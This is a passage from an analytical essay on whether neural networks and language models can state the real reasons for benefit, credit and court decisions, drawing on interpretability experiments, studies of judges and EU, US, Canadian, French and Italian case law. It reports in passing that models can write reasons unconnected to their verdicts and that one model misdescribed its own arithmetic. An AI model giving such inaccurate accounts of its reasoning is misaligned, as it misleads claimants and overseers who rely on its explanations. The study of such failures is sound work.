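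The arithmetic is right, but an investigator has more than the output. The weights are fixed after training, and she can record the inputs. If the weights are 0.5 and 0.3 and the inputs are 1.2 and 0.9, she can calculate that the first input contributed exactly 0.60 and the second 0.27. Symbolic systems also fail Saba's test if only the output is available, because "refused" could result from failing any of the six conditions. A proof trace is possible because the program records its steps, and a network's operator can keep a record too.

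Saba's stronger objection is that such a record would consist of meaningless numbers. He argues that a hidden unit does not stand for anything by itself, and that once units combine, their separate contributions are lost. This was a fair description of the 793 numbers in the small benefit network, but the replacement experiments are evidence that it isn't true of everything in a language model. If swapping one internal component replaces Texas with California and changes the answer to Sacramento, it is hard to deny that the original component stood for Texas in that computation. The researchers found that component by looking at patterns across many neurons.

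These results also count against the second premise. The researchers worked out what one component stood for by observing when it was active and what changed when they replaced it, without having to reverse the whole computation. Ordinary arithmetic also has meaning without being invertible, since 12 may come from 7 plus 5 or from 6 plus 6. Saba could reply that Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted parts that combine systematically in every context, and that 76 successes in 192 trials is not systematic. That would be a reasonable objection to the claim that these models reason like logic programs, but it doesn't show that their reasons are unrecoverable.

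The first premise is sound for legal purposes, because a claimant can't dispute a meaningless number. But it doesn't require the hidden units to have meanings. The counterfactual about the woman of 43 exposes the network's rule using only "age" and "benefit", which everyone understands. Saba is correct that counterfactuals don't show how the network works inside, but they still provide a partial explanation.

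His argument therefore does not prove that recovery is impossible. The practical argument that current methods recover too little better supports step 4, the claim that neural networks cannot supply their operative reasons.

### What applying a principle would look like

Barez and colleagues define a faithful explanation as a correct "causal abstraction" of the model's computation. This is a simplified account whose parts correspond to things in the model and affect one another in the way the account describes. For a language model that had the hospital scheme in its prompt and refused the woman of 62, an investigator would have to find at least the following:

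- something that stands for "out-patient", whatever words the file uses for it;
- something that stands for "nearer than the limit", and that changes if someone rewrites the limit in the prompt from 50 miles to 10;
- a point where the two combine as the rule requires;
- no other influence that the rule doesn't allow and that helped to produce the refusal.

Replacement experiments could test whether a network combines the two facts as the rule requires. If the investigator changes only "out-patient" to "in-patient" inside the network, the decision for a claimant 20 miles away should change from refusal to grant, and the decision for a claimant 70 miles away should change from grant to refusal. The network that adds half a point for each fact would fail this test, because the change would raise both claimants' scores. Lindsey et al. and Gurnee et al. have run such experiments on questions about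 capitals and spiders, but not on a legal rule in which one fact reverses the effect of another.

Changing the distance limit in the scheme's text tests whether the model takes the rule from that text. One of the small networks that Steging and colleagues trained followed the distance rule almost perfectly, but it had never received the text, so it would keep using 50 miles after an amendment. It had learned the rule's content without any link to the statute that gives the rule its authority. An official could supply that link by checking what the network had learned against the statute and repeating the check whenever the law changed.

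For the man who lives 47 miles away in a straight line and 53 by road, the model must also decide how to measure distance. An investigator might find the component that makes this choice. The choice would be made for a reason only if it depended on something relevant, such as the purpose of the benefit. If telling the model that the scheme exists to cover travel costs switched it from straight-line to road distance, that would be some evidence of such a reason. If changing the man's surname switched it just as easily, the investigator would have found a cause of the choice but no justification for it.

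Ruling out other influences is the hardest part. An authority that suspects age influenced a refusal can suppress the model's representation of age and see whether the refusal stands. But the Spanish passage shows that the same information may also affect the decision by a route the investigator has missed. Ruling out influences that nobody suspects would require a nearly complete account of the computation, and a circuit graph always leaves some of the computation in error nodes, which have no interpretation.

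## Whether human judges and officials meet the same standard

Nobody has a nearly complete account of how an official reaches a decision either. If step 2 of the argument requires proof that the stated reasons are the ones that produced the decision, it may exclude officials and judges along with neural networks.

### The double-standard objection

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, worry that critics measure automated decisions against an unrealistically high standard, possibly because they overestimate how transparent people can be. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, opposes this view and reduces it to two premises:

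1. Opaque AI decision-makers are at least as transparent as human ones.
2. If so, the concern that opaque AI should be more transparent is mistaken.

Zerilli and colleagues doubt that officials reliably know even their own motivating reasons. This objection goes further than the comparison with neurons, which Sarid and Ben-Zvi reject.

The second premise is questionable whatever the evidence about people. If judges often don't know why they ruled as they did, that is a fault in judging, and a machine with the same fault is not acceptable just because judges share it. Still, someone or something has to decide the 62-year-old woman's claim, and if neither the official nor the network can meet the standard, the authority can't use it as a reason to prefer the official.

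### What people know about their own reasons

The classic evidence for the first premise comes from *Telling More Than We Can Know*, a 1977 paper by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. In one study, shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was best. The pair on the far left was chosen by 12 per cent of shoppers, and the pair on the far right by 40 per cent. None mentioned position as a reason, and almost all denied its influence when asked about it directly.

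In another study, closer to a courtroom situation, students watched a filmed interview with a teacher who had a foreign accent and behaved either warmly or coldly. Those who saw the warm version found his accent and appearance appealing, while those who saw the cold version found them irritating. The students denied that liking or disliking him had affected these ratings. Some thought instead that his accent had made them dislike him.

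Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their choices by asking what would plausibly cause such a choice, without being able to observe the process itself. These explanations are correct when the plausible cause happens to be the real one. Claude 3.5 Haiku made a similar mistake when it misdescribed how it had added two numbers.

But choosing stockings is a poor model of deciding a benefit claim, because the shoppers had no real difference to detect and no procedure to follow. When an official checks a claim against six conditions on a form and refuses it because it fails the distance rule, the cause of her refusal is obvious, and her report of it is probably true. The evidence is more worrying for discretionary decisions, such as whether someone is of good character.

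### An appeal before federal judges

In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave 32 US federal judges 55 minutes to decide a real war crimes appeal from an international tribunal, with small changes to the file. The briefs focused on one easily understood legal issue. The researchers varied the precedent, which was weak in every version, and personal characteristics of the defendant that were legally irrelevant but made him more or less sympathetic. Each judge saw only one combination.

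The precedent had no detectable effect on whether judges affirmed the conviction, but affirmance rates for the two defendants differed by 45 per cent. Law professors who answered a survey expected the precedent to matter more than the defendant. The judges' written reasons discussed the precedent, other legal points and policy, but did not mention the defendant's characteristics.

If the gap is in percentage points, the choice of defendant decided the outcome for at least 45 in every 100 judges. The others may have given entirely truthful reasons, but the opinions don't show which judges were affected. The result also doesn't show that anyone lied. No judge saw both defendants, so a judge could have felt more lenient towards one without being able to compare that with how they felt about the other.

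The experiment was small, though. If half of the judges had each version and about half of them affirmed, the standard error of a difference between the two groups would be roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times 0.5}{16}+\frac{0.5\times 0.5}{16}}\approx 0.18$$

so any measured difference has a margin of about 35 percentage points either way. The precedent could have shifted the rulings by 20 or 30 points without the experiment detecting it. A judge can also discuss a weak precedent honestly and then decline to follow it. The silence about the defendant is therefore better evidence against the written reasons than the missing effect of precedent.

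In a later experiment, Spamann and colleagues (2021), in *Judges in the Lab*, gave an international criminal appeal to 299 judges from seven countries and again found no effect of precedent. Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 federal judges a car accident case and found no effect of sympathy, and at best weak evidence that the law affected the outcome. The bias towards sympathetic parties therefore does not appear in every case, but experiments have repeatedly found that the law has a weak influence. Holste and Spamann (2023), in *Experimental Investigations of Judicial Decision-Making*, call this influence "puzzlingly weak", though they count only a few experiments that measure it directly.

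### The same appeal before a language model

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave the war crimes appeal to OpenAI's GPT-4o. Precedent strongly affected its rulings, but sympathy did not. *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (2024) had already reported the same pattern for 91 students at elite US law schools. Judges showed the opposite pattern.

| Who decided | Case | Effect of the law | Effect of sympathy |
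|---|---|---|---|
| 32 US federal judges | War crimes appeal | None detected | Affirmance rates 45 per cent apart |
| 91 US law students | War crimes appeal | Strong | No strong association |
| GPT-4o | War crimes appeal | Strong | None found |
| 61 US federal judges | Car accident | Weak at best | None found |

In *Study*, a news report on the experiment, Mousicos (2025) gives rough percentages. GPT-4o followed precedent in over 90 per cent of cases and the students in 85 per cent, while sympathy swayed the judges 65 per cent of the time. The three can't be ranked because the judges' figure measures something different.

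Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o decide more like a judge. They asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule, and they explicitly told it to consider sympathy. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025) reports that GPT-4o would acknowledge the sympathetic facts but dismiss them as legally irrelevant. Posner and Saran had the language model Claude draft this summary, then edited it lightly.

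GPT-4o's explanations therefore matched its rulings on both factors the experiment varied. It treated sympathy as irrelevant, and sympathy did not change the outcome. On this one appeal, GPT-4o came closer to meeting step 2 than the federal judges did. It also did better than the models in the authority-swap audit, whose verdicts often stayed the same when the researchers replaced the cited law.

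This is real but limited evidence about the model's reasons. Something that was the same in every version, such as the order of the briefs, could have influenced the model without anyone noticing. Running one appeal many times gives a precise estimate for that appeal but not for any other. A model can also follow a precedent without grasping why it applies. GPT-4o would have produced much the same results if it had simply sided with whichever party the earlier ruling favoured. To rule that out, the researchers would need versions in which the precedent differs from the new case in some important way, as *NoMeasures* differs from *Bribed*.

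In a 2026 lecture covered by the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner said of AI systems that "it's not clear that the reasons are the motivations for their actual decisions". He described another experiment, in which AI models and human judges decided which jurisdiction's law applied to a dispute. The models applied the rules consistently and without mistakes, while the judges disagreed with one another and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong.

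His explanation is that models learn from the "official story" of law, the formal reasoning in published opinions, and have no access to what actually influenced the judges' decisions. If he is right, a model could follow the stated reasons more closely than the judges who wrote them.

In other experiments, models were more susceptible to irrelevant influences. NYU Shanghai's *Large Language Models as Jurors* reports that models acting as jurors in sexual assault cases varied less than people but showed the same psychological biases. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026), simulated jurors formed early impressions that were hard to shift, and ideology or affinity with the defendant drove their decisions. The researchers had assigned these jurors diverse personal profiles, so some of the bias may come from those profiles.

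### Whether departing from precedent is a strength

Posner and Saran interpret their result in the judges' favour. *Cyber-U*, by Norton and Rapoport, quotes their argument that judges can depart from a rule when following it would have bad moral or social consequences. They add that GPT-4o decided like the students, so unless students are better judges than professionals, GPT-4o must be the worse judge.

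The comparison with students is weak evidence. Experience can teach judgment, but it can also make people more confident in their sympathies, and the experiment doesn't show which happened. Even if the judges departed from precedent wisely, they did not admit their reasons. The court in *Riggs v. Palmer* also reached a result that the statute's words did not support, but it named the principle it relied on, so the grandson's lawyers could dispute it. A prosecutor who lost the war crimes appeal because the defendant was likeable could not have disputed that reason, because the opinion would not have mentioned it.

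GPT-4o's formalism is also less fixed than its behaviour suggested. Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law and disregarded the legal rules when told to decide by justice, while people balanced the two.

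These models are no longer the newest, and later ones may balance law and justice better. But the finding shows that a decision can depend on something that is in neither the statute nor the case file. If the authority's instructions determine whether law or fairness prevails, whoever wrote them made part of the decision. A refusal letter that lists only the rule and the facts would leave out that part.

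### Questioning the decision-maker

A common reply to the double-standard objection is that people can answer questions. In Norton and Rapoport's article, for example, Rapoport, a law professor, asked Norton, a bankruptcy judge, what she does when the law forces her to set a bad precedent. Norton answered that she would follow the law, but would probably either rule from the bench without writing an opinion or add a footnote regretting the result. A lawyer who read only her written opinions would not learn that she might rule from the bench for this reason.

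Questioning decision-makers is a good way to learn about considerations they know of and are willing to reveal, but a poor way to detect influences that people sincerely deny, such as the position of the stockings. A language model's answers to questions about its decisions have a similar weakness.

An investigator can give a model the same file again with one fact changed, and the model need not retain any memory of the first attempt. This would not work with a judge, who would realise what the researchers were testing if she received the war crimes appeal a second time with a more likeable defendant. Spamann and Klöhn therefore had to compare different judges, so they learned about the group but not why any one judge ruled as she did.

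Unlike a model, however, an official who gives a false account of her reasons risks her reputation and perhaps her job, which gives her an incentive to think before she answers. Giving reasons may also improve her decision, as Henry LJ claimed. Katz and Zamir found that requiring reasons affected people's decisions but had little effect on the models'. Requiring a model to write reasons may therefore produce a letter without improving the decision, even though better decisions are part of the requirement's purpose.

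### Commitment to like cases

Frederick Schauer offered another basis for valuing reasons in his 1995 article *Giving Reasons*. He argued that a reason is more general than the decision it supports, so giving one commits the speaker, at least provisionally, to deciding the same way in other cases it covers.

Suppose a man lives 47 miles from the hospital in a straight line and 53 by road. His wife is an out-patient, and the official refuses his claim because distance "means straight-line distance". The next week, another man applies with the same distances, but his wife is an in-patient, so he must live within 50 miles to qualify. He does by the official's own measure, so she must grant his claim, even if she chose straight-line distance the first time only because she wanted to refuse.

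The commitment binds her whether or not she was sincere. Schauer's argument therefore supports giving reasons but does little to support step 2. It also shows why the 47-mile letter is worth having, whatever the official's actual motive was.

Giving a reason in the first man's case commits a language model in the second only if the authority stores that reason and either supplies it with the next file or checks the new decision against it. Human offices also depend on records and supervisors to keep decisions consistent, since different officials may handle the two claims. But an official usually remembers what she wrote last week and can feel embarrassed at contradicting it, whereas with a model the authority has to build the whole safeguard.

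### Errors that vary and errors that repeat

People who do the same job make different mistakes, while models vary much less. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* compared GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges on two invented criminal cases, and the models' sentences differed from one another significantly less than the judges' did. Katz and Zamir also found far less variation in models than in people, and they discuss both the drawbacks and the advantages of this.

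Suppose 1,000 claims turn on the same exception, and there is a 10 per cent chance of misreading it. If a different official handles each claim and their errors are independent, about 100 claimants will lose wrongly, give or take 10 or so:

$$\sqrt{1000\times 0.1\times 0.9}\approx 9.5$$

Suppose 1,000 people are entitled to a benefit, and each claim has a 10 per cent chance of being wrongly refused. If officials decide the claims independently, about 100 people will lose wrongly, and a claimant's adviser can point to about 900 others in the same position who received the benefit. If one perfectly consistent model decides all the claims, there is a 90 per cent chance that nobody loses wrongly and a 10 per cent chance that everyone does. The expected number of errors is still 100, but if the model is wrong, the adviser may have nobody to point to. Claude Opus 4.6 repeated its mistakes in this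 way when Simpson and colleagues reran their spacecraft scenarios.

Real officials are less independent than this calculation assumes, because they share manuals and training. Fixed procedures such as Robodebt's can repeat an error just as widely as a model can. A uniform error is also easier to fix once somebody finds it, because one correction can fix every case.

Differences between models also matter. In *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, Rizner argues that a court or firm choosing a model for legal work is, at scale, choosing among competing philosophies of contract. He recommends disclosing the model and the prompts, and checking important advice across several systems. A second model would restore some of the disagreement that exposes errors among people, unless both models make the same misreading.

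In *Algorithmic and human decision making*, Günther and Kasirzadeh defend the double standard, arguing that algorithms need to be more transparent than people in two kinds of situation. There is a strong case for extra scrutiny of a system that decides every claim in the country because of its reach, even if it reported its reasons as accurately as the best official. This case most directly supports more testing of the system as a whole, which need not include a full account of each decision.

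Posner prefers human judges for close cases in particular: "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it." His preference depends on there being a person to argue with, not on humans being more transparent, since a coin flip provides no reason to trace. A language model can now respond to arguments at length, but it has no stake in them and, unless the authority arranges it, no obligation to decide the next case accordingly.

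### Testing consistency in place of sincerity

If sincerity is so hard to verify in people and models alike, an authority could test whether the stated reason holds across cases. For the woman of 62, the test might run as follows:

1. Write down the general rule that the stated reason implies: an out-patient's spouse who lives less than 50 miles away has no right to the benefit.
2. Change facts that the rule treats as irrelevant, such as her surname, or her age from 62 to 70. The refusal should stand.
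3. Change each fact that the rule relies on. If she lives 70 miles away, or if her husband is an in-patient, the model should grant the claim, because she meets the other five conditions.
4. Repeat each version several times.

A model with an undisclosed penalty for everyone under 65 would fail the third stage, because it would still refuse the claimant at 70 miles. The test is strict because it compares the model's decisions with its stated reason. It also starts from the claimant's file, so the result is evidence about her refusal as well as about the system in general. If the tester adds an in-patient's spouse to the set, the test could also catch a model that measures distance by whichever method leads to a refusal.

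This meets part of what step 2 requires, because a reason that predicts how decisions change is likely to have had some influence on them. It cannot show that nothing else influenced them. If a file contains 20 other yes-or-no details, a tester can change them one at a time in 20 reruns and in pairs in another 190, but testing every combination would take more than a million. The tester could easily miss an influence that appears only when three details coincide.

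Deciding which cases are alike also requires legal judgment. If a model measures distance by road in the mountains and in a straight line elsewhere, the tester has to decide whether that is an inconsistency or a sensible distinction that the letter left out. When the test is "good character", people will disagree about most pairs of cases.

An authority could apply the same test to its officials by slipping invented files in among their real ones. The test would need many files and many officials, and anyone who recognised a repeated case would spoil the result. It would show whether the office as a whole ignores surnames, but the authority could seldom use it to tell a particular claimant why an official refused her.

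## What the law requires a public decision-maker to explain

An authority has to write to a claimant whose claim it refused, even if it can't be sure why its official refused it, and courts have long had to decide what such a letter must contain. Step 2 of the argument requires the operative reasons. A legal rule might require them too, or it might accept any sufficient justification, or even just a description of the system behind the decision. Judges and legislators use words like "reasons" and "explanation" for all three, so a neural network could satisfy one legal rule and break another.

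### The grounds the agency gave

In the late 1930s, managers of an American utility company bought its shares while a federal regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, was considering how to reorganise the company. The Commission refused to let them exchange those shares on the same terms as other shareholders, saying that earlier court rulings on managers' duties required the refusal. In *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), the US Supreme Court found that they did not. The Commission also argued in court that its experience with reorganisations justified the order. The Court would not consider this argument, because it judged an order only by the grounds "upon which the record discloses that its action was based".

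This rule demands less than step 2, though it sounds similar, as the later history of the case shows. The Commission reconsidered the case, made the same order again on the basis of its experience, and won in the Supreme Court in 1947. The second opinion can hardly have recorded what first led the Commission to its conclusion, since it had reached that conclusion years earlier. The Court required the agency itself, not its lawyers, to adopt a ground and state it before the court reviews the decision.

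Suppose an official refuses the 62-year-old woman out of dislike, but a colleague writes the refusal letter and cites the distance rule. Under *Chenery*, a court would judge the refusal by that stated ground. If the letter had instead cited her age, and the authority's lawyer had noticed the distance rule only in court, the court would normally return the case to the authority. The authority could then refuse her again under the distance rule.

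American courts seldom examine whether an official's stated reason for a decision was the real one. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the Supreme Court disapproved of questioning the Secretary of Agriculture about how he had reached a decision, and compared it to questioning a judge. Later cases allow such questioning after a strong showing of bad faith. The census case that Sarid and Ben-Zvi rely on, *Department of Commerce v. New York*, is a rare example of a successful challenge. There was evidence that the Secretary of Commerce had decided to add the citizenship question before looking for another department to request it.

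So a false reason can invalidate a decision, but the challenger needs evidence that it is false. If a neural network made the decision, rerunning the claim with different facts could provide some. Suppose the authority's letters cite the distance rule, and a lawyer shows that the network also refuses qualifying women under 65 who live 70 miles away. That would be evidence that the letters give a false reason. It is less clear that this would count as bad faith, because the doctrine developed to deal with officials who hide their reasons, whereas an authority might sincerely believe what its network's letters say.

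*Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983) concerns the quality of an agency's reasons. The US road safety agency had ordered carmakers to fit airbags or seat belts that fasten automatically. It revoked the order in 1981, mainly because the manufacturers planned to use automatic belts that owners could easily detach. The Supreme Court pointed out that this did not justify abandoning airbags, and that the agency had not considered requiring airbags alone. An agency must show a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made", and it may not rely on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider.

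Application, as used here, is the connection between facts and choice. A refusal sent to the man who lives 47 miles from the hospital in a straight line and 53 by road would leave out application if it mentioned only the 50-mile limit. But *State Farm* concerned safety rules for a whole industry, and a court would not expect the same depth of explanation in every benefit letter. The case may matter more when an agency decides to adopt a network. If the agency relied on a 99 per cent accuracy score and ignored evidence that the network skipped the distance condition, a court could find that it had overlooked an important aspect of the problem.

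The ban on improper factors applies to the reasons that actually led to a decision, so an agency that relied on a claimant's postcode has broken it, whatever reasons the agency gave in its decision letter. In practice, the court looks for improper factors in the agency's record, which would not show that a network relied on a postcode unless someone had tested for it.

### A justifiable outcome is not enough

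Canada's leading case concerns Alexander Vavilov, who was born in Toronto. Birth in Canada normally makes a person a citizen, but his parents turned out to be Russian agents living under false names, and the Registrar of Citizenship cancelled his certificate. She relied on an exception for children of diplomats and of any other "employee in Canada of a foreign government", wording that can easily be read to include spies.

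In *Canada v. Vavilov* (2019), the Supreme Court of Canada held that the cancellation was unreasonable. Neighbouring provisions and related laws suggested that the exception covered only people with diplomatic privileges and immunities, which Vavilov's parents did not have. The registrar based her decision on the analyst's report, which had not dealt with this evidence. In Wróblewski's terms, the decision followed from its premises, but the premise about the meaning of "employee" lacked external justification.

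The Court wrote that "it is not enough for the outcome of a decision to be justifiable". Where the law requires reasons, the decision-maker has to justify the outcome through the reasons it gives, and a court should not replace a flawed basis with a better one of its own. This counts against the view that a sound justification is enough no matter who thinks of it or when. It doesn't establish step 2, because the judges assessed the analyst's report as the reasons for the decision and did not ask what the registrar had thought. Slosser and Olsen, who think an official should defend the institution's reasons instead of reporting her own, could accept most of that.

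*Vavilov* also requires reasons to respond to a person's central arguments. If the man with the two distances writes that the benefit exists to cover travel costs, and that people travel by road, the reasons for refusing him must address that argument. A classifier that only outputs a score such as 0.04 can't provide a response, but a language model can write one, and it may be good.

The Court reasoned that if a decision-maker ignores a central argument, people may doubt that it was "actually alert and sensitive" to the case. Judges treat the reasons as evidence of how carefully someone thought. This inference is reasonable for an official, who would find it hard to write a detailed reply to an argument without considering it. It is weaker for a language model, which can produce a detailed reply even if the argument had no effect on its verdict. A court that applied *Vavilov* to a machine-written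 letter in the usual way might therefore give it too much credit.

Canadian courts can decline to send a case back to the decision-maker when only one outcome is possible. The 62-year-old woman might show that the authority's reasoning was seriously flawed and still not receive the benefit, because the distance rule makes her ineligible.

### A phone contract for €10 a month

European data-protection law starts from a person's right to know what others do with her data. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. An organisation may make such a decision only if a contract with the person requires it, she explicitly consents, or a law authorises it and protects her interests. Under Article 15(1)(h), she can then ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

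The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, interpreted that phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, case C-203/22. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her credit standing as insufficient. An Austrian court had already ruled that the firm broke the GDPR by not giving her meaningful information, and the remaining dispute was about what the firm had to do to comply. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a legal commentary on the case, reports that her credit score was good. If so, seeing the score would have made the refusal harder to understand.

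The Court held that the firm had to explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" so that she could understand which of her data it had used and how. Sending her the algorithm would not be enough. According to a report on the judgment by the data-protection blog datenschutz notizen, a detailed account of every step in the process would not be enough either. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, because its purpose is to let her understand the decision and challenge it.

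A printout of the 793 numbers in the small benefit network would fail this test. A full proof trace might fail too, because a program with hundreds of rules can produce a trace that is accurate and complete but far too long for a claimant to use. Its operator would have to shorten it, and choosing what to leave out is a source of error that step 3 of the argument does not account for.

The word "actually" brings this judgment closer to step 2 than *Chenery* or *Vavilov* does. If a second model composed a plausible reason afterwards, that reason would not describe what the firm had done with the customer's data. But "principles" here means the method by which the firm turned data into a credit profile, not legal norms, as it does in the argument. The firm has to say truthfully how it reached the assessment, but this duty doesn't require it to show that the assessment was right.

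### What a neural credit score could disclose

The judgment does not exempt methods that are hard to explain. Take an invented network that scores customers from 0 to 1,000 using their income, missed payments and time at their current address, and an operator that accepts scores of 600 or more. A customer scores 560. She has one missed payment on record, has lived at her address for a year and earns €2,000 a month. The firm reruns the network with some of these facts changed:

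| Change to her record | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 560 | Refused |
| No missed payment | 640 | Accepted |
| Five years at the address | 590 | Refused |
| Income of €3,000 a month | 585 | Refused |
| Five years at the address and income of €3,000 | 595 | Refused |

The firm could tell her which three facts it used, where each came from, what score the operator required, and that the missed payment changed the result. If the missed payment was someone else's, she can have the record corrected. The Court said it could be appropriate to tell people how far a change in their data would have altered the result, which is a form of counterfactual explanation. Every line of the table describes what this network does, so the firm can produce the table without understanding any of the network's weights.

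The last line shows why the firm should also test combinations of changes. A longer stay at the address adds 30 points and a higher income adds 25, but both changes together bring the customer's score only to 595, so she would be refused again. If she saw only the separate results, she would expect a score of 615.

Real credit models can be harder to describe. A network with 200 inputs uses all of them in its arithmetic, and a list of 200 items is not concise. To name only the five that mattered most, the firm has to rely on some method of measuring influence, with the weaknesses that SHAP and LIME have. A language model that reads a customer's whole correspondence is even harder to describe, since any sentence might have affected the decision. The Court also left national courts to decide whether a given explanation is good enough, and a strict judge might want more than reruns of the model.

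Even so, a firm whose network has a modest number of defined inputs could probably comply using existing tools. To that extent, EU law does not treat neural networks as incapable of explanation, and it requires much less than the complete account that step 2 seems to need. The firm could still fail to report an influence it never tested, but its duty to state which data it used gives the customer some protection. For example, if postcode is an input, the customer is entitled to know that.

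Dun & Bradstreet argued that parts of its method were trade secrets. The Court ruled that a firm making this claim must give the disputed information to the data-protection authority or a court, which then weighs the firm's interests against the customer's and decides how much she may see. A national law may not exclude access as a general rule whenever a trade secret is at stake. According to Datenschutz notizen, Austria had such a law, section 4(6) of its Data Protection Act, which its authorities and courts may no longer apply. If the method were a neural network, a judge could learn almost nothing from a file of its weights, and would need to run the model or appoint an expert who could.

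### When the decision-maker is a public authority

Dun & Bradstreet is a private firm, and a phone company doesn't need a statute to turn down a customer. The GDPR also binds public authorities, but they must give legal reasons for their decisions as well as the explanation the GDPR requires.

Suppose an authority in the EU decided claims for the hospital benefit with the network that marks down everyone under 65. If the woman of 62 asked how the authority had used her data, it could truthfully answer that the network would have granted her claim if she were 65. That is the operative reason, but it does not justify the refusal, because women qualify at 60. The refusal letter might instead cite the distance rule, which is a good justification but had nothing to do with the outcome. Each document could look fine on its own, but if she obtained both, she could see that they gave different reasons.

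This right covers only fully automated decisions. In the *SCHUFA* case of December 2023, the Court of Justice made it harder for an authority to avoid the right by having an official sign each refusal. It held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. By the same logic, a network's score may count as an automated decision if an official nearly always follows it. If she considers the score alongside other evidence and sometimes departs from it, Article 22 probably does not apply.

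### France's bar on self-revising algorithms

France has dealt with the public side directly. In 2018, Parliament passed a law that let the administration make some individual decisions by algorithm alone, and a group of senators challenged it. The Conseil constitutionnel's *Décision n° 2018-765 DC du 12 juin 2018* (2018) upheld this part of the law. The Conseil, which reviews French laws against the constitution, listed three conditions that an administration has to meet:

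1. The decision must state that an algorithm produced it, and the person can ask for the main features of how the algorithm works. If the administration can't disclose its operating principles without revealing a protected secret, it may not rely on the algorithm alone.
2. The person must be able to appeal within the administration, which may not then decide on the algorithm alone. A court can also review the decision and demand the algorithm's characteristics.
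3. The algorithm must not process sensitive data, such as data on health, ethnic origin, political opinions or religion.

The French condition on secrets is stricter than the EU judgment. Dun & Bradstreet can ask a court to balance its interests against the customer's, but a French administration that can't disclose how its algorithm works may not use it as the sole basis for decisions.

The last condition would rule out fully automating the hospital benefit, because whether someone is an in-patient or an out-patient is almost certainly health data. The ban applies to any algorithm, so a hand-written program that printed a perfect proof trace would be banned as well as a neural network. The condition protects people from certain uses of their data, whether or not anyone can trace the decision.

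The senators worried mainly about "self-learning" algorithms. They argued that if an algorithm revises its own rules, the administration can't know which rules it applied to a given person. The Conseil largely agreed. It held that whoever is responsible for the system must have enough control over it, and over how it changes, to explain to the person in detail and in intelligible form how it handled their case. The Conseil therefore concluded that an administration may not rely solely on algorithms that can revise the rules they apply without the administration's control and validation.

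### A network frozen after training

Most neural networks in use do not change between one claim and the next, because their developers fix the weights after training. Such a network does not revise anything, so on a literal reading the bar does not cover it. If the developers later retrain it, the administration can test and approve the new version, which would also satisfy the wording.

Two other passages of the decision create more difficulty. The Conseil described the law as allowing algorithms to assess people by rules and criteria that the responsible authority has defined in advance, and as not permitting the use of rules other than the law in force. Bench-Capon's first network had fixed criteria before it decided any new claims, but nobody at the authority had chosen them, and they left out distance. An authority that doesn't know what a network's criteria are doesn't seem to have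 defined them, although one could argue that it did so by choosing the training cases and approving the result.

The duty to explain is a greater obstacle than the ban on self-revising algorithms, which the Conseil derived from that duty. Freezing a network's weights means that two claimants with the same file are judged by the same criteria, which is valuable, but it doesn't reveal what those criteria were. The ban probably doesn't cover a frozen network, since it no longer revises itself, but the reasoning behind the ban applies to any network whose handling of a case the administration can't explain in detail. The Conseil did not discuss frozen networks, and a French court might read the decision more narrowly.

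To be able to explain its decisions, an authority would need to validate the system with tests that isolate one condition at a time, like those of Steging and colleagues. A high score on ordinary claims would not be enough.

An authority that rents a language model from a supplier faces a related problem, because the supplier could change the model without announcing it, as may have happened between Simpson and colleagues' two rounds of tests. The authority would then lose the control that the Conseil demanded, even though the algorithm had not revised itself. The authority could reduce this risk by insisting on a fixed version and repeating its tests regularly.

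### Translating the formula into a rule

Italy's highest administrative court, the Council of State, reached its position in disputes over where teachers were posted. After a 2015 school reform, the education ministry used a computer program to assign teachers to posts across the country. Some teachers were sent to distant provinces while posts they had wanted went to lower-ranked colleagues, and nobody could tell them why.

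In judgment no. 2270 of April 2019, the court ruled for a group of these teachers. It treated the algorithm as a general administrative rule in mathematical form, so it had to be as open as any other such rule. People must be able to know who designed it, how it was developed, what priorities it applies and which data it selects. An explanation must translate the formula into the legal rule behind it, so that citizens and judges can understand it. The court held that the procedure was defective because it was impossible to understand how the program had assigned the posts, and that this was enough by itself.

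In judgment no. 8472 of December 2019, the judges added that a person must be able to check the algorithm's decision and confirm or reject it, and that the algorithm must not discriminate. They also gave suppliers less protection than the EU court later gave Dun & Bradstreet, reasoning that a company that provides software for the exercise of public power has to accept the openness that comes with that power.

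The Italian rulings focus more on the general rule than on the reasons given to the individual. The ministry's program followed instructions that somebody had written, so some legal rule lay behind the formula. A trained network may have no such rule behind it. Steging and colleagues' best network followed the hospital conditions so closely that an authority could state them as its rule and support that claim with test results. An accurate translation of Bench-Capon's first network would be a rule that ignores distance and pays pensioners' benefits to children. The statute contains no such rule, so the translation would have exposed the fault before it affected anyone's benefits.

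The two judgments differ on discretion. In April, the court said software could not exercise it, and that officials had to settle discretionary questions when they designed the program. In December, it saw no reason in principle to keep algorithms out of discretionary decisions. An authority could therefore use a model to help judge whether an applicant is of good character, but it would still have to explain the rule the model applied, which is hardest for terms like "good character".

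### The right to explanation in the AI Act

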